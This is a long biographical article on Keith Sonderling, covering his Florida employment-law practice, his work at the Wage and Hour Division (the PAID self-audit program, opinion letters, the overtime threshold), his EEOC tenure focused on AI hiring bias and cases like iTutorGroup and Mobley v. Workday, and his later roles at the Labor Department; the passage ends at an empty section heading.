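# Keith Sonderling: his career from Florida labor lawyer to US Secretary of Labor, and his work on AI in employment

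## Education, Florida law practice and the Wage and Hour Division

Keith Sonderling is an American employment lawyer and the 31st United States Secretary of Labor. The Senate confirmed him on September 30, 2026, and he took the oath two days later, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Apart from a few months in 2024, he has worked in the federal government since 2017, first on wage law, then on discrimination law, and since 2025 at or near the top of the Labor Department. He became known for his work on the use of artificial intelligence to screen and choose job applicants.

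The Labor Department administers and enforces federal laws on wages, workplace safety, and retirement and health benefits. Its Wage and Hour Division enforces federal minimum wage and overtime law, chiefly the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA) of 1938, along with the rules on child labor and family leave. The division had 1,800 staff in 2016 to enforce laws that cover more than 135 million workers, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a separate body with five members, enforces the federal laws against discrimination at work.

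Those laws cover two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, as when a manager throws out every application from people over 50. Disparate impact occurs, even without such a motive, when a neutral practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate and the employer cannot justify the practice. For example, a rule that clerks must be able to lift 100 pounds would turn away more women than men, and an employer whose clerks never lift anything would struggle to justify it.

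### A management-side practice in Florida

Sonderling earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Florida and, in 2008, a law degree from Nova Southeastern University. That November he joined Gunster, one of Florida's oldest and largest law firms, as an associate in West Palm Beach. He became a partner in March 2015.

Sonderling was a management-side employment lawyer, representing employers rather than workers or unions. Much of that work is advising employers before any dispute, for example on whether a dismissal would stand up in court or which staff must get overtime. The rest is defending them when a worker sues or files a charge with the EEOC. He did both, according to CUPA-HR (2019), an association of university personnel officers that later urged the Senate to confirm him to the EEOC.

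One of his clients was Florida Atlantic University, a public university in Boca Raton. It had fired James Tracy, a tenured professor who argued on a blog that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. Tracy sued in 2016, saying the university had punished him for speech protected by the First Amendment. The university said it had fired him for refusing to file required forms about outside activities, not for the blog. Employment cases often depend on the employer's motive, so its lawyers try to show a lawful, documented reason for its decision. A federal jury sided with the university in December 2017, after Sonderling had left for Washington.

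He also helped choose judges in Florida, where the governor fills appeals court vacancies from a list drawn up by a nominating commission. Governor Rick Scott appointed Sonderling to the commission for the Fourth District Court of Appeal in November 2012, when he was 29, and he became its chair in October 2016. Scott, by then a US senator, introduced him at his February 2025 nomination hearing and told the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions that seats on nominating commissions had historically gone to the most senior lawyers in the state (*Nomination of Keith Sonderling to Serve as Deputy Secretary of Labor*, 2026).

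### Three posts in two years

Sonderling joined the Wage and Hour Division in September 2017 as a senior policy adviser, its first political appointee under President Donald Trump. Bryan Jarrett led the division from that October until around the end of 2018. Sonderling became deputy administrator in January 2019 and acting administrator on February 1, as the employment law blog Workforce Bulletin reported in *DOL Names New Acting Wage and Hour Administrator* (2019). He led the division for just under three months, then returned to being deputy when Cheryl Stanton, whom the Senate had confirmed on April 10, took the oath as administrator. The U.S. Department of Labor announced her swearing-in on April 29 in *Cheryl Marie Stanton Becomes New Administrator* (2019).

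Jarrett was in charge of the division when it launched its best-known program of the period, in March 2018, and Sonderling was an adviser. Some accounts wrongly put Sonderling in charge at the time, including *Former EEOC Commissioner and Acting WHD Administrator Keith Sonderling Announced as Pick* (Kelley and Riboni, 2025) and a written question to him from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

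Sonderling told the Senate committee that the division had achieved "back-to-back record-breaking enforcement recoveries for workers" during his years there, and the department makes the same claim. The totals support it. The division recovered about $304 million in back wages in fiscal 2018 and about $322 million in fiscal 2019, after roughly $270 million in 2017. But these sums cover the whole agency and every wage law it enforces, and much of the money came from investigations by career staff. Sonderling helped run the division in those two years and headed it for a small part of the second, so his share of the credit is hard to measure.

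### The return of opinion letters

An opinion letter is an official written answer on how wage law applies to the facts described in a request. The request usually comes from an employer or its lawyer, and the division chooses whether to reply. Opinion letters create no new law, but a company that followed one in good faith can use that as a defense against a claim for back pay, even if a court later reads the law differently.

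The division had issued these letters for more than 70 years when the Obama administration replaced them with general guidance in 2010. Labor Secretary Alexander Acosta reversed that on June 27, 2017, as the U.S. Department of Labor announced in *US Department of Labor reinstates Wage and Hour opinion letters* (2017). Sonderling arrived almost three months later and contributed to the work that followed. In January 2018 the division reissued 17 letters from the last months of the George W. Bush administration that Obama's officials had withdrawn, as Employment Law Worldview reported in *U.S. Department of Labor Reinstates Previously Rescinded Wage and Hour Opinion Letters* (2018). The division then issued new letters, some of them Sonderling's own. Kelley and Riboni count 80 letters over Trump's first term, against six under President Joe Biden by January 2025.

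The department relaunched the opinion letters in June 2025, when Sonderling was Deputy Secretary. In these letters the division rules on facts that only one side has described, a weakness that mattered little for routine questions about pay but a good deal in the 2019 letter on gig work.

### PAID: reporting your own wage violations

The program Markey asked about was Payroll Audit Independent Determination (PAID). Employers in the program report their own wage violations and pay the back wages they owe, and the U.S. Department of Labor waives the penalties. The department announced PAID on March 6, 2018, as a pilot of about six months, and later extended it. In 2019, Workforce Bulletin described Sonderling as a strong proponent of the program, and the department has since called him "instrumental" in developing it.

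To use the program, an employer first audited its own payroll. If it found a violation, such as staff wrongly classed as exempt from overtime, it worked out whom it had underpaid, for which weeks and by how much, and answered a screening questionnaire on the department's website. It also had to agree to correct the practice. The department turned away employers already in litigation or under investigation over the same practice, and no employer could use the program repeatedly for the same violation.

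The division then checked the back-wage figures but did not investigate the merits of the issue the employer had reported, according to *DOL Extends PAID Program*, by the law firm Littler. Once the division approved the figures, the employer paid all the back wages in the next payroll cycle and sent proof. The division expected the process to take 90 days. It issued no press release and kept the employer's name confidential, unless someone obtained it through a public records request.

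Under PAID, an employer that owed a worker $1,000 in overtime paid only the $1,000, and a worker who accepted it gave up the right to sue under the FLSA over that violation for that period. A worker who sues under the FLSA and wins can collect the $1,000 plus an equal amount in "liquidated damages", and the employer also pays the worker's lawyer. The government can add civil penalties if the violation was repeated or willful.

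The department argued that workers were still better off because they received the money quickly and in full, without paying legal fees or risking a loss in court. The waiver covered only the violations at issue, and the audit was supposed to stop the underpayment from continuing.

Critics thought PAID favored employers over workers. Eleven state attorneys general, led by Eric Schneiderman of New York, wrote to the department in April 2018 with several concerns, including that workers might have to waive their rights under state law, which can be more generous than federal law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Department of Labor restarts employer-friendly “self-audit” compliance program* argues that employers will commit more violations if violations cost them less, and estimates that wage theft costs American workers up to $50 billion a year. The National Employment Law Project's *President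 Trump Nominates Keith Sonderling to be Deputy Secretary of U.S. DOL* calls PAID a "wage theft amnesty program".

PAID helped workers whose employers would otherwise have kept quiet and never been caught, because it recovered money those workers would not have seen. But it let employers who were facing a lawsuit pay less, at their workers' expense. The published totals don't show how often each happened, but they do show that the program was small. It collected more than $7 million for nearly 11,000 workers, or about $640 each, according to a March 2025 department release reprinted by Right Now Oregon. That is roughly one percent of what the division recovered in fiscal 2018 and 2019 combined, so PAID can have contributed little to the record collections.

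The Biden administration ended the PAID program on January 29, 2021, nine days after taking office. Jessica Looman, then the division's senior official, said in the U.S. Department of Labor's release *US Department of Labor ends program that allowed employers to self-report* (2021) that the program had "deprived workers of their rights" and put law-abiding employers at a disadvantage. The department also said in the release that PAID had "prohibited" workers from taking private action. That is slightly overstated, because under the FLSA the waiver takes effect when a worker accepts the payment. However, a worker who receives an unexpected check may not understand what cashing it gives up.

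In 2025 Markey asked Sonderling to commit to protecting workers' right to sue, regardless of how a violation came to light. Sonderling replied, without mentioning lawsuits, that he would work with the division's staff to ensure that workers' rights were protected and that employers got clear guidance.

The U.S. Department of Labor relaunched PAID on July 24, 2025, four months after Sonderling became Deputy Secretary, as one of several self-audit programs at six agencies. In the announcement, *US Department of Labor launches self-audit programs*, he praised self-audits as a way to build "a culture of compliance and trust". The new version also covers violations of the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives workers unpaid leave for illness or a new child. HR Dive reported that workers can decline the employer's offer and that the department can reject an employer's application.

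Under one of the new rules, an employer that has already repaid its workers cannot use PAID for that violation because the division did not supervise the payment, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. A company that corrects a mistake within a week therefore gets no release from lawsuits, while one that withholds the money until the division has checked the figures does. Earlier that July, the department had also said that it would stop seeking liquidated damages in any settlement reached before litigation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Return of the PAID Program*. PAID therefore offers employers less than it did in 2018, and the release is now most of its attraction.

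### The overtime threshold

Sonderling led the division for three months during a busy period for rulemaking. When Stanton took over, the division had three proposals out for public comment, of which the overtime proposal would affect the most workers.

The FLSA requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours worked beyond 40 a week. It exempts employees who do executive, administrative or professional work and earn a salary above a set minimum. That minimum had been $23,660 a year since 2004, so a shop manager on $30,000 could work 55 hours a week for no extra pay. The Obama administration had issued a rule to double the minimum to $47,476, but a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule in November 2016, days before it was due to take effect.

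Sonderling led many of the public sessions where employers and workers gave their views on a replacement. In March 2019, when he was acting administrator, the division proposed a threshold of $35,308. The final rule, issued that September under Stanton, set it at $35,568 from January 1, 2020. A manager earning $30,000 now had to get either overtime or a raise, but the change did nothing for one earning $40,000, whom the Obama rule would have covered. The Biden administration raised the threshold in 2024, but another judge of the same Texas court struck down the increase that November, which restored the 2019 figure.

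One of the other two proposals dealt with which bonuses and benefits count when an employer calculates overtime. The other, which Sonderling signed, narrowed the conditions under which a second company, such as a franchisor, shares responsibility for a worker's wages. The division made that rule final in 2020, and Biden's Labor Department rescinded it the following year.

### The gig-work letter

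On April 29, 2019, the day of the announcement about Stanton, the division published opinion letter FLSA2019-6. The U.S. Department of Labor (2019) quoted Sonderling, still acting administrator, in the release. A company, which the department did not name, had asked whether the people who found work through its platform were its employees. The letter called the company a "virtual marketplace", an app or website that connects consumers with people who provide services such as driving, delivery, cleaning and plumbing. The answer mattered because independent contractors have no right to the federal minimum wage or overtime.

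The division applied a six-factor test that it draws from Supreme Court decisions. The factors are:

- how much control the company has over the worker
- how permanent the relationship is
- what the worker invests in equipment or helpers
- how much skill and initiative the work takes
- whether the worker can make a profit or a loss
- how far the work forms part of the company's own business

All six factors pointed toward contractor status on the facts the company gave. The workers chose their own hours and jobs, bought their own supplies and could take work from rival platforms. The company did not train or supervise them. On the last factor, the division reasoned that the company's business was making referrals, and that its users did the cleaning or driving that followed. "As a matter of economic reality, they are working for the consumer," the division concluded in the letter, as quoted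 by the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2019).

Critics disagree with the division on that last step. The worker is a customer of the app if the product is an introduction, but if it is a clean house or a ride, the platform looks much more like an employer because the worker produces what it sells. Markey described the same arrangement to Sonderling as one in which workers got their assignments, pay and supervision from an app. The National Employment Law Project says the letter made it much easier to treat workers as contractors. Strictly, the letter covered only one company, and a platform that set shifts or disciplined its workers could not safely have relied on it. But Kelley and Riboni, who approve of the letter, say that several federal courts have followed its analysis, so its influence went well beyond the company that requested it.

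Sonderling replied in writing to Markey that employers and workers both need clarity about who counts as an employee. The department had also said in 2019 that its test was longstanding and unchanged. This is true of the six factors, but it does not show whether the division weighed them correctly.

The employers' lawyers Markey and Weissman (2019) report in an update to *DOL Weighs Whether Gig Economy Workers Are Employees* that the Biden administration withdrew the letter on February 19, 2021, saying it was reconsidering the whole question of contractor status. The division reinstated the letter under a new number in May 2025, two months after Sonderling returned as Deputy Secretary. In 2019, he had stayed on as Stanton's deputy, and that July Trump nominated him to the EEOC.

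## EEOC commissioner and the turn to AI in hiring

Sonderling waited 14 months for his seat on the EEOC, largely because of a dispute over who should be appointed with him. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners can come from one party, and by custom the Senate advanced Republican and Democratic nominees together. In May 2019 the Republican majority took up Janet Dhillon's nomination without a Democratic one, and was accused in a speech in the Congressional Record of casting aside the bipartisan process. When Trump nominated Sonderling that July, he again named no Democrat.

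Business groups had hoped for a deal by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Nominee Must Wait Until Next Year for Senate Confirmation* (2019). But Sonderling's nomination lapsed, and Trump renewed it in March 2020, this time alongside a Democratic nominee, the civil rights lawyer Jocelyn Samuels.

The Senate confirmed Sonderling on September 22, 2020, by 51 votes to 42, as its *Today's Senate Floor Activity* (2020) shows. Several accounts, including the EEOC's announcement (2020) and an HR Dive report (2020), give the result as 52 to 41. That was the earlier vote to end debate, in which the Democrats Doug Jones, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema sided with the Republicans, according to the Congressional Record (2020). The Senate confirmed Samuels a day later.

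Trump also made Sonderling vice chair, a post he held until President Biden gave it to Samuels in January 2021. Sonderling's term as commissioner expired on July 1, 2024. Commissioners can stay for another 60 days if they have no successor, and he stayed until the end of August.

### What one commissioner can do

The chair runs the EEOC and sets its agenda, but a majority of commissioners must approve any new regulation or formal guidance. The chair can publish technical assistance documents without a vote because they only explain existing law.

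An ordinary commissioner can vote, give speeches and publish articles, but the speeches and articles do not bind the agency. A commissioner can also sign a "commissioner charge", which starts an investigation without a complaint from a worker. Career staff then handle it much like any other charge.

The EEOC has less power to write rules than the Wage and Hour Division. Its main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Sonderling told Federal News Network that the commission has "very limited rule-making authority" under Title VII, while his old division could "make a rule on anything".

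For almost two years after Biden took office, Republicans had a 3–2 majority on the commission while a Democrat, Charlotte Burrows, chaired it, so neither side could make policy alone. The commission was tied after Dhillon left in late 2022, until Kalpana Kotagal joined in August 2023 and gave the Democrats a majority that could outvote Sonderling.

They did so twice in April 2024. The first vote was on the rule under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, a 2022 law that requires employers to accommodate limitations related to pregnancy, for example with extra breaks or time off. The rule counted abortion as a condition related to pregnancy. Sonderling and the other Republican, Andrea Lucas, voted against the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republican EEOC Commissioner Sonderling to Exit as Term Ends* (2024). Conservative critics said Congress had meant to help women stay at work through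 a pregnancy and had not mentioned abortion. The majority answered that Congress had taken the wording from Title VII, where the EEOC and courts had long read it to include abortion, and that the rule did not make employers pay for abortions.

The second was on new guidance about workplace harassment. It advised employers that the EEOC might treat misgendering a worker, or denying a worker the bathroom that matches their gender identity, as harassment. The majority relied on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 Supreme Court decision that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. Opponents replied that *Bostock* was about firing and had expressly left open the question of bathrooms.

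Much of the public criticism of both documents came from Lucas, and Sonderling did not necessarily agree with all of it. In May 2025, federal judges in Louisiana and Texas struck down the provisions on abortion and gender identity.

### How he came to AI

Sonderling said he took up AI because employers were already using it for personnel decisions without guidelines. On Deloitte's *Ignite your AI curiosity with Keith Sonderling*, a 2022 podcast, he described software that screened résumés, interviewed applicants, predicted what pay a candidate would accept and, in some cases, told workers they were fired. He said he wanted the technology to "flourish". Employers already faced the problem of bias in hiring software, but most headlines then were about robots replacing workers, which he called "a futuristic conversation".

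He was making this case in public by September 2021, less than a year after joining. In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Bias Needs EEOC Oversight, Official Says* (2021), he said it was unfair for companies to face lawsuits over these tools while the agency in charge of the law "has said nothing". The opinion letters at the Wage and Hour Division came from the same concern, that the government should tell employers what the law requires before penalizing them for getting it wrong.

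In that interview, he also said he was interested in using a commissioner charge to investigate AI discrimination, and he thought that the more he spoke about it, the more likely someone with inside information would be to come forward. The EEOC keeps charges confidential, so the public cannot tell whether he ever signed one involving AI. By August 2024, he was saying in the Washington Examiner's *Employee civil rights protections at risk under AI DEI hiring discrimination* (2024) that the commission generally does not start its own investigations.

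Others had raised the subject before Sonderling. The EEOC held a public meeting on big data in hiring in 2016, and ten Democratic senators wrote to the agency about hiring algorithms in December 2020. But Sonderling spoke about it constantly, often to technology companies and investors that rarely heard from the EEOC. When he left, he counted raising the agency's visibility on AI among his successes (Gurrieri, 2024, *EEOC's Sonderling Touts AI, Compliance Work As Successes*).

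### The commission's own work on AI

As EEOC chair, Burrows launched the Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness in October 2021. The initiative set up listening sessions and internal working groups, and promised technical assistance. Sonderling tends to say "we" when he talks about the agency's AI work, which makes it easy to credit him with all of it.

The first document, published in May 2022, dealt with disability. Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* describes one of its examples, a knowledge test that applicants take with a mouse and keyboard. Someone who knows the answers but has limited use of their hands could fail it. The employer has to offer that person another way to take the test, even if it bought the software from a vendor.

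The second document, in May 2023, explained how to check whether a hiring tool has a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects. Both were technical assistance, so the commissioners did not vote on them. Sonderling had called for such guidance and recommended both documents to employers, but he could not issue them himself. The EEOC withdrew them in 2025.

The advocacy group Upturn complained in *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* that the disability documents were "limited in scope" and covered only screening tests and similar scoring. It wanted the EEOC to tell workers which other systems employers use on them, including surveillance, and when they can ask for an accommodation.

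### The argument for relying on existing law

Sonderling set out his position in two law review articles. *The Promise and The Peril* (Sonderling, Kelley and Casimir, 2022) reviews federal, state, local and foreign responses to AI in employment and recommends a "deregulatory approach" with best practices for employers. Bradford Kelley was then Sonderling's chief counsel and later co-wrote the favorable 2025 account of Sonderling's record at the Wage and Hour Division. *Filling the Void* (Sonderling and Kelley, 2023) argues that the private sector should stay at the front of the debate on responsible AI, in collaboration with government.

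Sonderling thought discrimination law already covered AI and did not want to exempt AI from it, so "deregulatory" is a slightly misleading word for his position. Employers make a limited number of decisions about people, such as hiring, firing, pay and promotion, and Title VII applies to each of them whether a manager or a computer makes the decision. An employer cannot avoid liability by arguing that "the robot made the decision", as he put it on the Deloitte podcast.

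In his view, the employer is therefore responsible for the result even if a vendor built the tool. He told the law firm Jackson Lewis' podcast *We Get AI for Work* (2024) that the company is "100 percent liable". This rule is hard on employers, many of whom cannot inspect the software they buy. But it gives them a reason to question the vendor before they sign, and it keeps them from avoiding their legal duties by outsourcing résumé screening.

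Sonderling was optimistic that good software could reduce bias in hiring. An interviewer who sees that a candidate is pregnant may start to think about the cost of her leave. Software can hide a candidate's name, age and sex, or give the manager only a transcript of the answers. But he also pointed out that a transcription program may catch only half of what a candidate with a strong accent says, which could lead to a worse candidate getting the higher score.

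Sonderling distinguished bad data from bad use. For bad data, he often cited a résumé tool that analyzed a company's best employees and identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the strongest signs of success. Another of his usual examples was an experimental Amazon tool that was trained on ten years of mostly male applicants and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Bad use can happen even when the software has no flaws. A recruiter with a perfectly balanced set of applicants can filter for men aged 20 to 25 and reject thousands of people with a few clicks.

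The Amazon case casts doubt on Sonderling's claim, which he repeated to Jackson Lewis, that a properly designed and carefully used tool can "absolutely remove human bias". Hiding an applicant's sex does little if the software can infer it from a college or a sports team. Sonderling knew about such proxies and said that AI could mask them too, but this requires someone to identify them first.

Sonderling recommended that employers audit their tools before using them on real applicants and keep checking them afterwards. He wanted them to repeat the audit whenever the job changed, for example when the experience required rose from three years to four. He also supported some regulation. New York City already required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, and he told Jackson Lewis that a yearly requirement was "a good thing" because it gave employers a benchmark. But he opposed burdens heavy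 enough to deter employers from using AI.

### What an audit measures

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.5. The four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, flags any ratio below 0.8. At least 48 women would have had to pass for the tool to meet the rule.

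A low ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law. If the women sue under Title VII, they have to show that the tool caused the gap and that the gap is too large to be due to chance, which it is with these numbers. The employer must then show that the tool is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the tool scores typing speed, for instance, the employer needs evidence that faster typists do this job better. That usually means a validation study, which compares people's scores with their performance at work. Even with a good study, the employer loses if the women can show that it refused to adopt another method that would work as well and produce a smaller gap.

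An employer can pass the four-fifths test and still be liable for discrimination. If a large employer's hiring tool passes 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. But 1,000 more women would have passed at the men's rate, and chance cannot plausibly explain a ten-point gap among 20,000 people. Courts often look at statistical significance for this reason. Passing the test also does not protect an employer that rejected someone because of her sex.

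The EEOC's 2023 document called the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and warned employers that meeting it might not be enough. The rule is clear, but an employer that relies on it alone can still lose in court. Sonderling was less careful on the Jackson Lewis podcast, where he said the rule gave employers "a clear way" to check their assessments.

### Applicants who cannot see the tool

Critics of this approach mostly agree with Sonderling that existing law covers AI hiring tools, but they object that rejected applicants have no practical way to use it. Workers are at a "severe information disadvantage", according to the ACLU's *Letter to Chair Burrows re EEOC priorities on automated systems* (2024), and current laws do not explicitly require employers to tell them about these systems. A rejected woman in the group with the 30% pass rate sees only her own rejection. She does not know that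 software scored her or how the other 199 applicants did.

Sonderling had been saying much the same since 2021. He told the Washington Examiner that the EEOC depends on complaints, that people cannot complain about an algorithm they have never heard of, and that "the biggest issue is disclosure". He also said companies keep quiet about using AI because a rejected candidate might blame it and sue.

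Yet in a December 2023 interview with Politico, he had favored leaving disclosure to employers, with more guidance from the government. These positions are hard to reconcile. If enforcement depends on applicants knowing about the tool, and companies have good reason not to tell them, voluntary disclosure will leave most applicants unaware of it.

His partial answer was that software can leave a better record than a human interviewer. A company can write down which skills its tool looks for and tell a rejected candidate which ones were missing, while nobody can inspect a manager's private thoughts. This is an advantage only if the company shares the record or a court orders it to. Even then, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment* (Alcorn, 2026) argues that opaque algorithms make it harder for plaintiffs to prove what caused a disparity.

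Voluntary audits don't fill the gap. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.5 may fix the tool, as Sonderling hoped, and applicants benefit without knowing it. But the audit also creates a record that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against the employer, so a cautious company may choose not to do one. Farley and Lansang (2025) want the government to require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards, as in financial accounting. Even PAID, the self-reporting program for wage violations, had government staff check the employer's figures, whereas a purely voluntary system for hiring tools requires no outside check.

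### iTutorGroup

In 2023 the EEOC reached its first settlement over automated hiring, with iTutorGroup, a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The commission had sued in 2022, accusing the company of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000. The settlement also brought five years of EEOC monitoring, according to the website AI Standard of Care.

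The case supports Sonderling's view that the law did not need updating. An age limit in software is disparate treatment, which a 1967 statute already covered. But the software was a simple filter, so the case did not test whether the law is adequate when a system learns a bias that nobody wrote into it.

It came to light because one rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few people would think to try this, and the same test would reveal much less about a tool that weighs hundreds of details at once.

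### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, and got none of them. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

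Sonderling's account of the law gave little basis for such a suit. He told Jackson Lewis that only a company, a staffing agency or a union can make an employment decision under Title VII, so only they can be liable. But the statute's definition of "employer" also includes an employer's agent. In a brief in the case, the EEOC argued that a vendor becomes an agent when employers give it significant authority to act for them, for example by relying on its screening results. Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024 without mentioning the brief, according to *Workday AI bias suit suggests hiring lessons for employers*. That November, Sonderling was still listing only companies, staffing agencies and unions.

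The ruling does not relieve employers of liability. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Employers can't outsource discrimination* (2026) tells them that if their hiring process produces a disparate impact, "you own it". Sonderling was right that employers are liable, but he was too quick to rule out vendor liability. The vendor may be the only defendant an applicant can identify and the only one that can see the results across many employers.

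In May 2025 Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Federal agencies pulled back from enforcing disparate impact rules that year, but private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

Charles River Associates' *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) noted that it was still unclear whether the algorithms had produced measurable differences between groups, or whether human reviewers had reduced or worsened them. The merits were still undecided in March 2026, three years after Mobley sued, and Workday and its customers held the pass rates that would help settle the matter.

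## Deputy Secretary, acting posts and Secretary of Labor

Sonderling thought about moving to the private sector when he left the EEOC in August 2024, but instead worked on the transition to the second Trump administration. He led the Labor Department transition team, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. He also ran the EEOC team with Janet Dhillon, a Republican who had served with him at the agency.

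Trump chose Lori Chavez-DeRemer, a former Republican congresswoman from Oregon, as Secretary of Labor. She had co-sponsored a bill to make it easier to form unions, which worried employers. Several business groups proposed Sonderling as her deputy, and Trump named him on January 15, 2025. He started at the department on Inauguration Day as a senior adviser to the acting Secretary, Vince Micone, while he waited for Senate confirmation.

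### The hearing of February 2025

Sonderling appeared before the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on February 27, when the administration was already dismissing federal workers in large numbers. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, asked how many Labor Department employees had lost their jobs and how many of them were veterans. Sonderling said he did not know, and that as an adviser he had no authority over hiring and firing. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, pointed out that he had been asked some of the same questions at a staff interview the week before. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware said she had found figures with a Google search during the hearing.

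Sonderling could fairly cite his lack of authority when asked who had made the cuts, but that didn't explain why he came without the number.

Hassan also asked about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. The Labor Department's systems hold the identities of whistleblowers and medical information on people who claim workers' compensation. Hassan said the department was also investigating complaints from Musk's own employees, so access to its data could help his businesses. Sonderling replied that unions had sued over DOGE's access and that the Justice Department was handling the case. He said he trusted the department's career lawyers and ethics officers to prevent conflicts of interest, but he named no safeguard he would add. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, said she shared Hassan's concern and suggested that a plain promise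 of confidentiality would calm people.

Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, asked about the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which polices discrimination by companies with federal contracts. Trump had rescinded the 1965 executive order behind most of its work, and Murray said the office had announced that same day that it would cut 90% of its staff. Sonderling said he had not seen the report. He argued that no worker had lost any civil rights protection, because Title VII still applied and the EEOC enforced it. The department would keep enforcing two other laws that protect veterans and people with disabilities who work for contractors.

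The change made violations harder to find, although Sonderling was right about workers' rights. The EEOC depends mostly on complaints, as he had often said. A woman who does not know what her male colleagues earn is unlikely to file one about pay. The contractor office could examine a company's pay without a complaint. Murray gave the example of a large financial company that agreed in 2024 to pay $4.2 million over alleged sex discrimination after such a review.

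The Senate confirmed Sonderling as Deputy Secretary on March 12, 2025, in a 53–46 vote that PLANADVISER's *Labor Secretary Nominee Sonderling Faces Senate Questions on Ethics, AI* describes as partisan. The Senate committee that considered his nomination had unanimously approved him for the EEOC in 2020.

### Running the department

The Deputy Secretary is the department's second in command and chief operating officer, and oversees daily operations, including planning, the budget, computer systems and personnel. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee, put the department's size at 17,000 employees and its budget at $14 billion.

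Sonderling took on more duties because Chavez-DeRemer was often absent. He met with the heads of the enforcement agencies and set policy. In January 2026 he spoke to the press about the monthly jobs report, which is usually the Secretary's task. He also helped select candidates for the EEOC and for the National Labor Relations Board, which runs union elections and rules on disputes between unions and employers.

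He is therefore responsible for more of the department's record than most deputies would be, though not all of it. For example, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. At his hearing that February, Sonderling had called the bureau independent of the department and promised to help it get the resources it needed.

The policies most easily traced to him are the return of opinion letters and of the PAID program, both of which he had worked on in Trump's first term. In January 2026 he also said the department would seek to open workplace retirement plans to private equity, which buys companies outside the stock market, and private credit, which lends to companies directly. Supporters say ordinary savers should have access to investments that large pension funds have held for decades. Critics point to higher fees and to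 the difficulty of pricing and selling these assets. A worker who changes jobs and wants to move her savings needs a price and a buyer for them.

### Libraries and minority businesses

In March 2025 Trump ordered several small agencies to shrink to the minimum the law required, and he put Sonderling in charge of two of them on top of his job as deputy. One was the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the main source of federal money for libraries and museums. Sonderling went to its office on March 20, the day of his appointment, with a team that included a member of DOGE.

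On March 31 the institute put its entire staff of about 75 on paid leave. In April Sonderling dismissed every member of its board. The institute also began cancelling grants, including the federal library grants to California, Connecticut and Washington State. The administration said it was carrying out the president's order to cut bureaucracy. Opponents said Congress had created and funded the institute, so the president could not close it by leaving it without staff or grants.

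The American Library Association and a public employees' union sued in Washington, D.C., where Judge Richard Leon briefly halted the cuts in May 2025. In June he declined to extend the order, partly because disputes over cancelled grants might belong in a different court. Twenty-one states also sued in Rhode Island, where Judge John McConnell ordered the administration in May to stop dismantling the institute and ruled on November 21 that the dismantling was unlawful. The institute restored the grants in December.

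The other agency was the Minority Business Development Agency, part of the Commerce Department, which funds centers that help minority-owned firms find loans and contracts. In April 2025 Nate Cavanaugh, a member of DOGE, invoked Sonderling's authority to end grants to those centers, which made Sonderling formally responsible for the cuts. McConnell's rulings also covered this agency. Both of Sonderling's acting terms had ended on November 16, five days before the final ruling.

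### Acting Secretary

Chavez-DeRemer resigned on April 20, 2026, after allegations that she had abused her position, and Sonderling became acting Secretary the same day. Trump was under no pressure to replace him quickly. Federal law normally limits how long an acting official can serve, but a separate statute lets the Deputy Secretary of Labor fill in for the Secretary. The Biden administration had read that statute as setting no time limit and kept Julie Su as acting Secretary for nearly two years.

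A month later the department rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 overtime rule, which would have raised the salary threshold for overtime exemption to $58,656 a year in January 2025. Under the rule, a manager earning $50,000 a year would have gained the right to overtime pay.

In *Sen. Murray's Opening Remarks at HELP Hearing on Keith Sonderling's Nomination*, Murray accused Sonderling of "slamming the door" on overtime for more than 4 million workers. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump's labor nominee touts experience and fraud prevention as he seeks confirmation* (2026) noted that a federal judge had already blocked the rule in the last months of Biden's presidency. No worker lost overtime pay because of the rescission in May 2026, but it ended the chance that an appeal would revive the rule. Sonderling's department also did not replace the rule with a smaller increase,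 something the division had done in 2019.

### Contractors and joint employers

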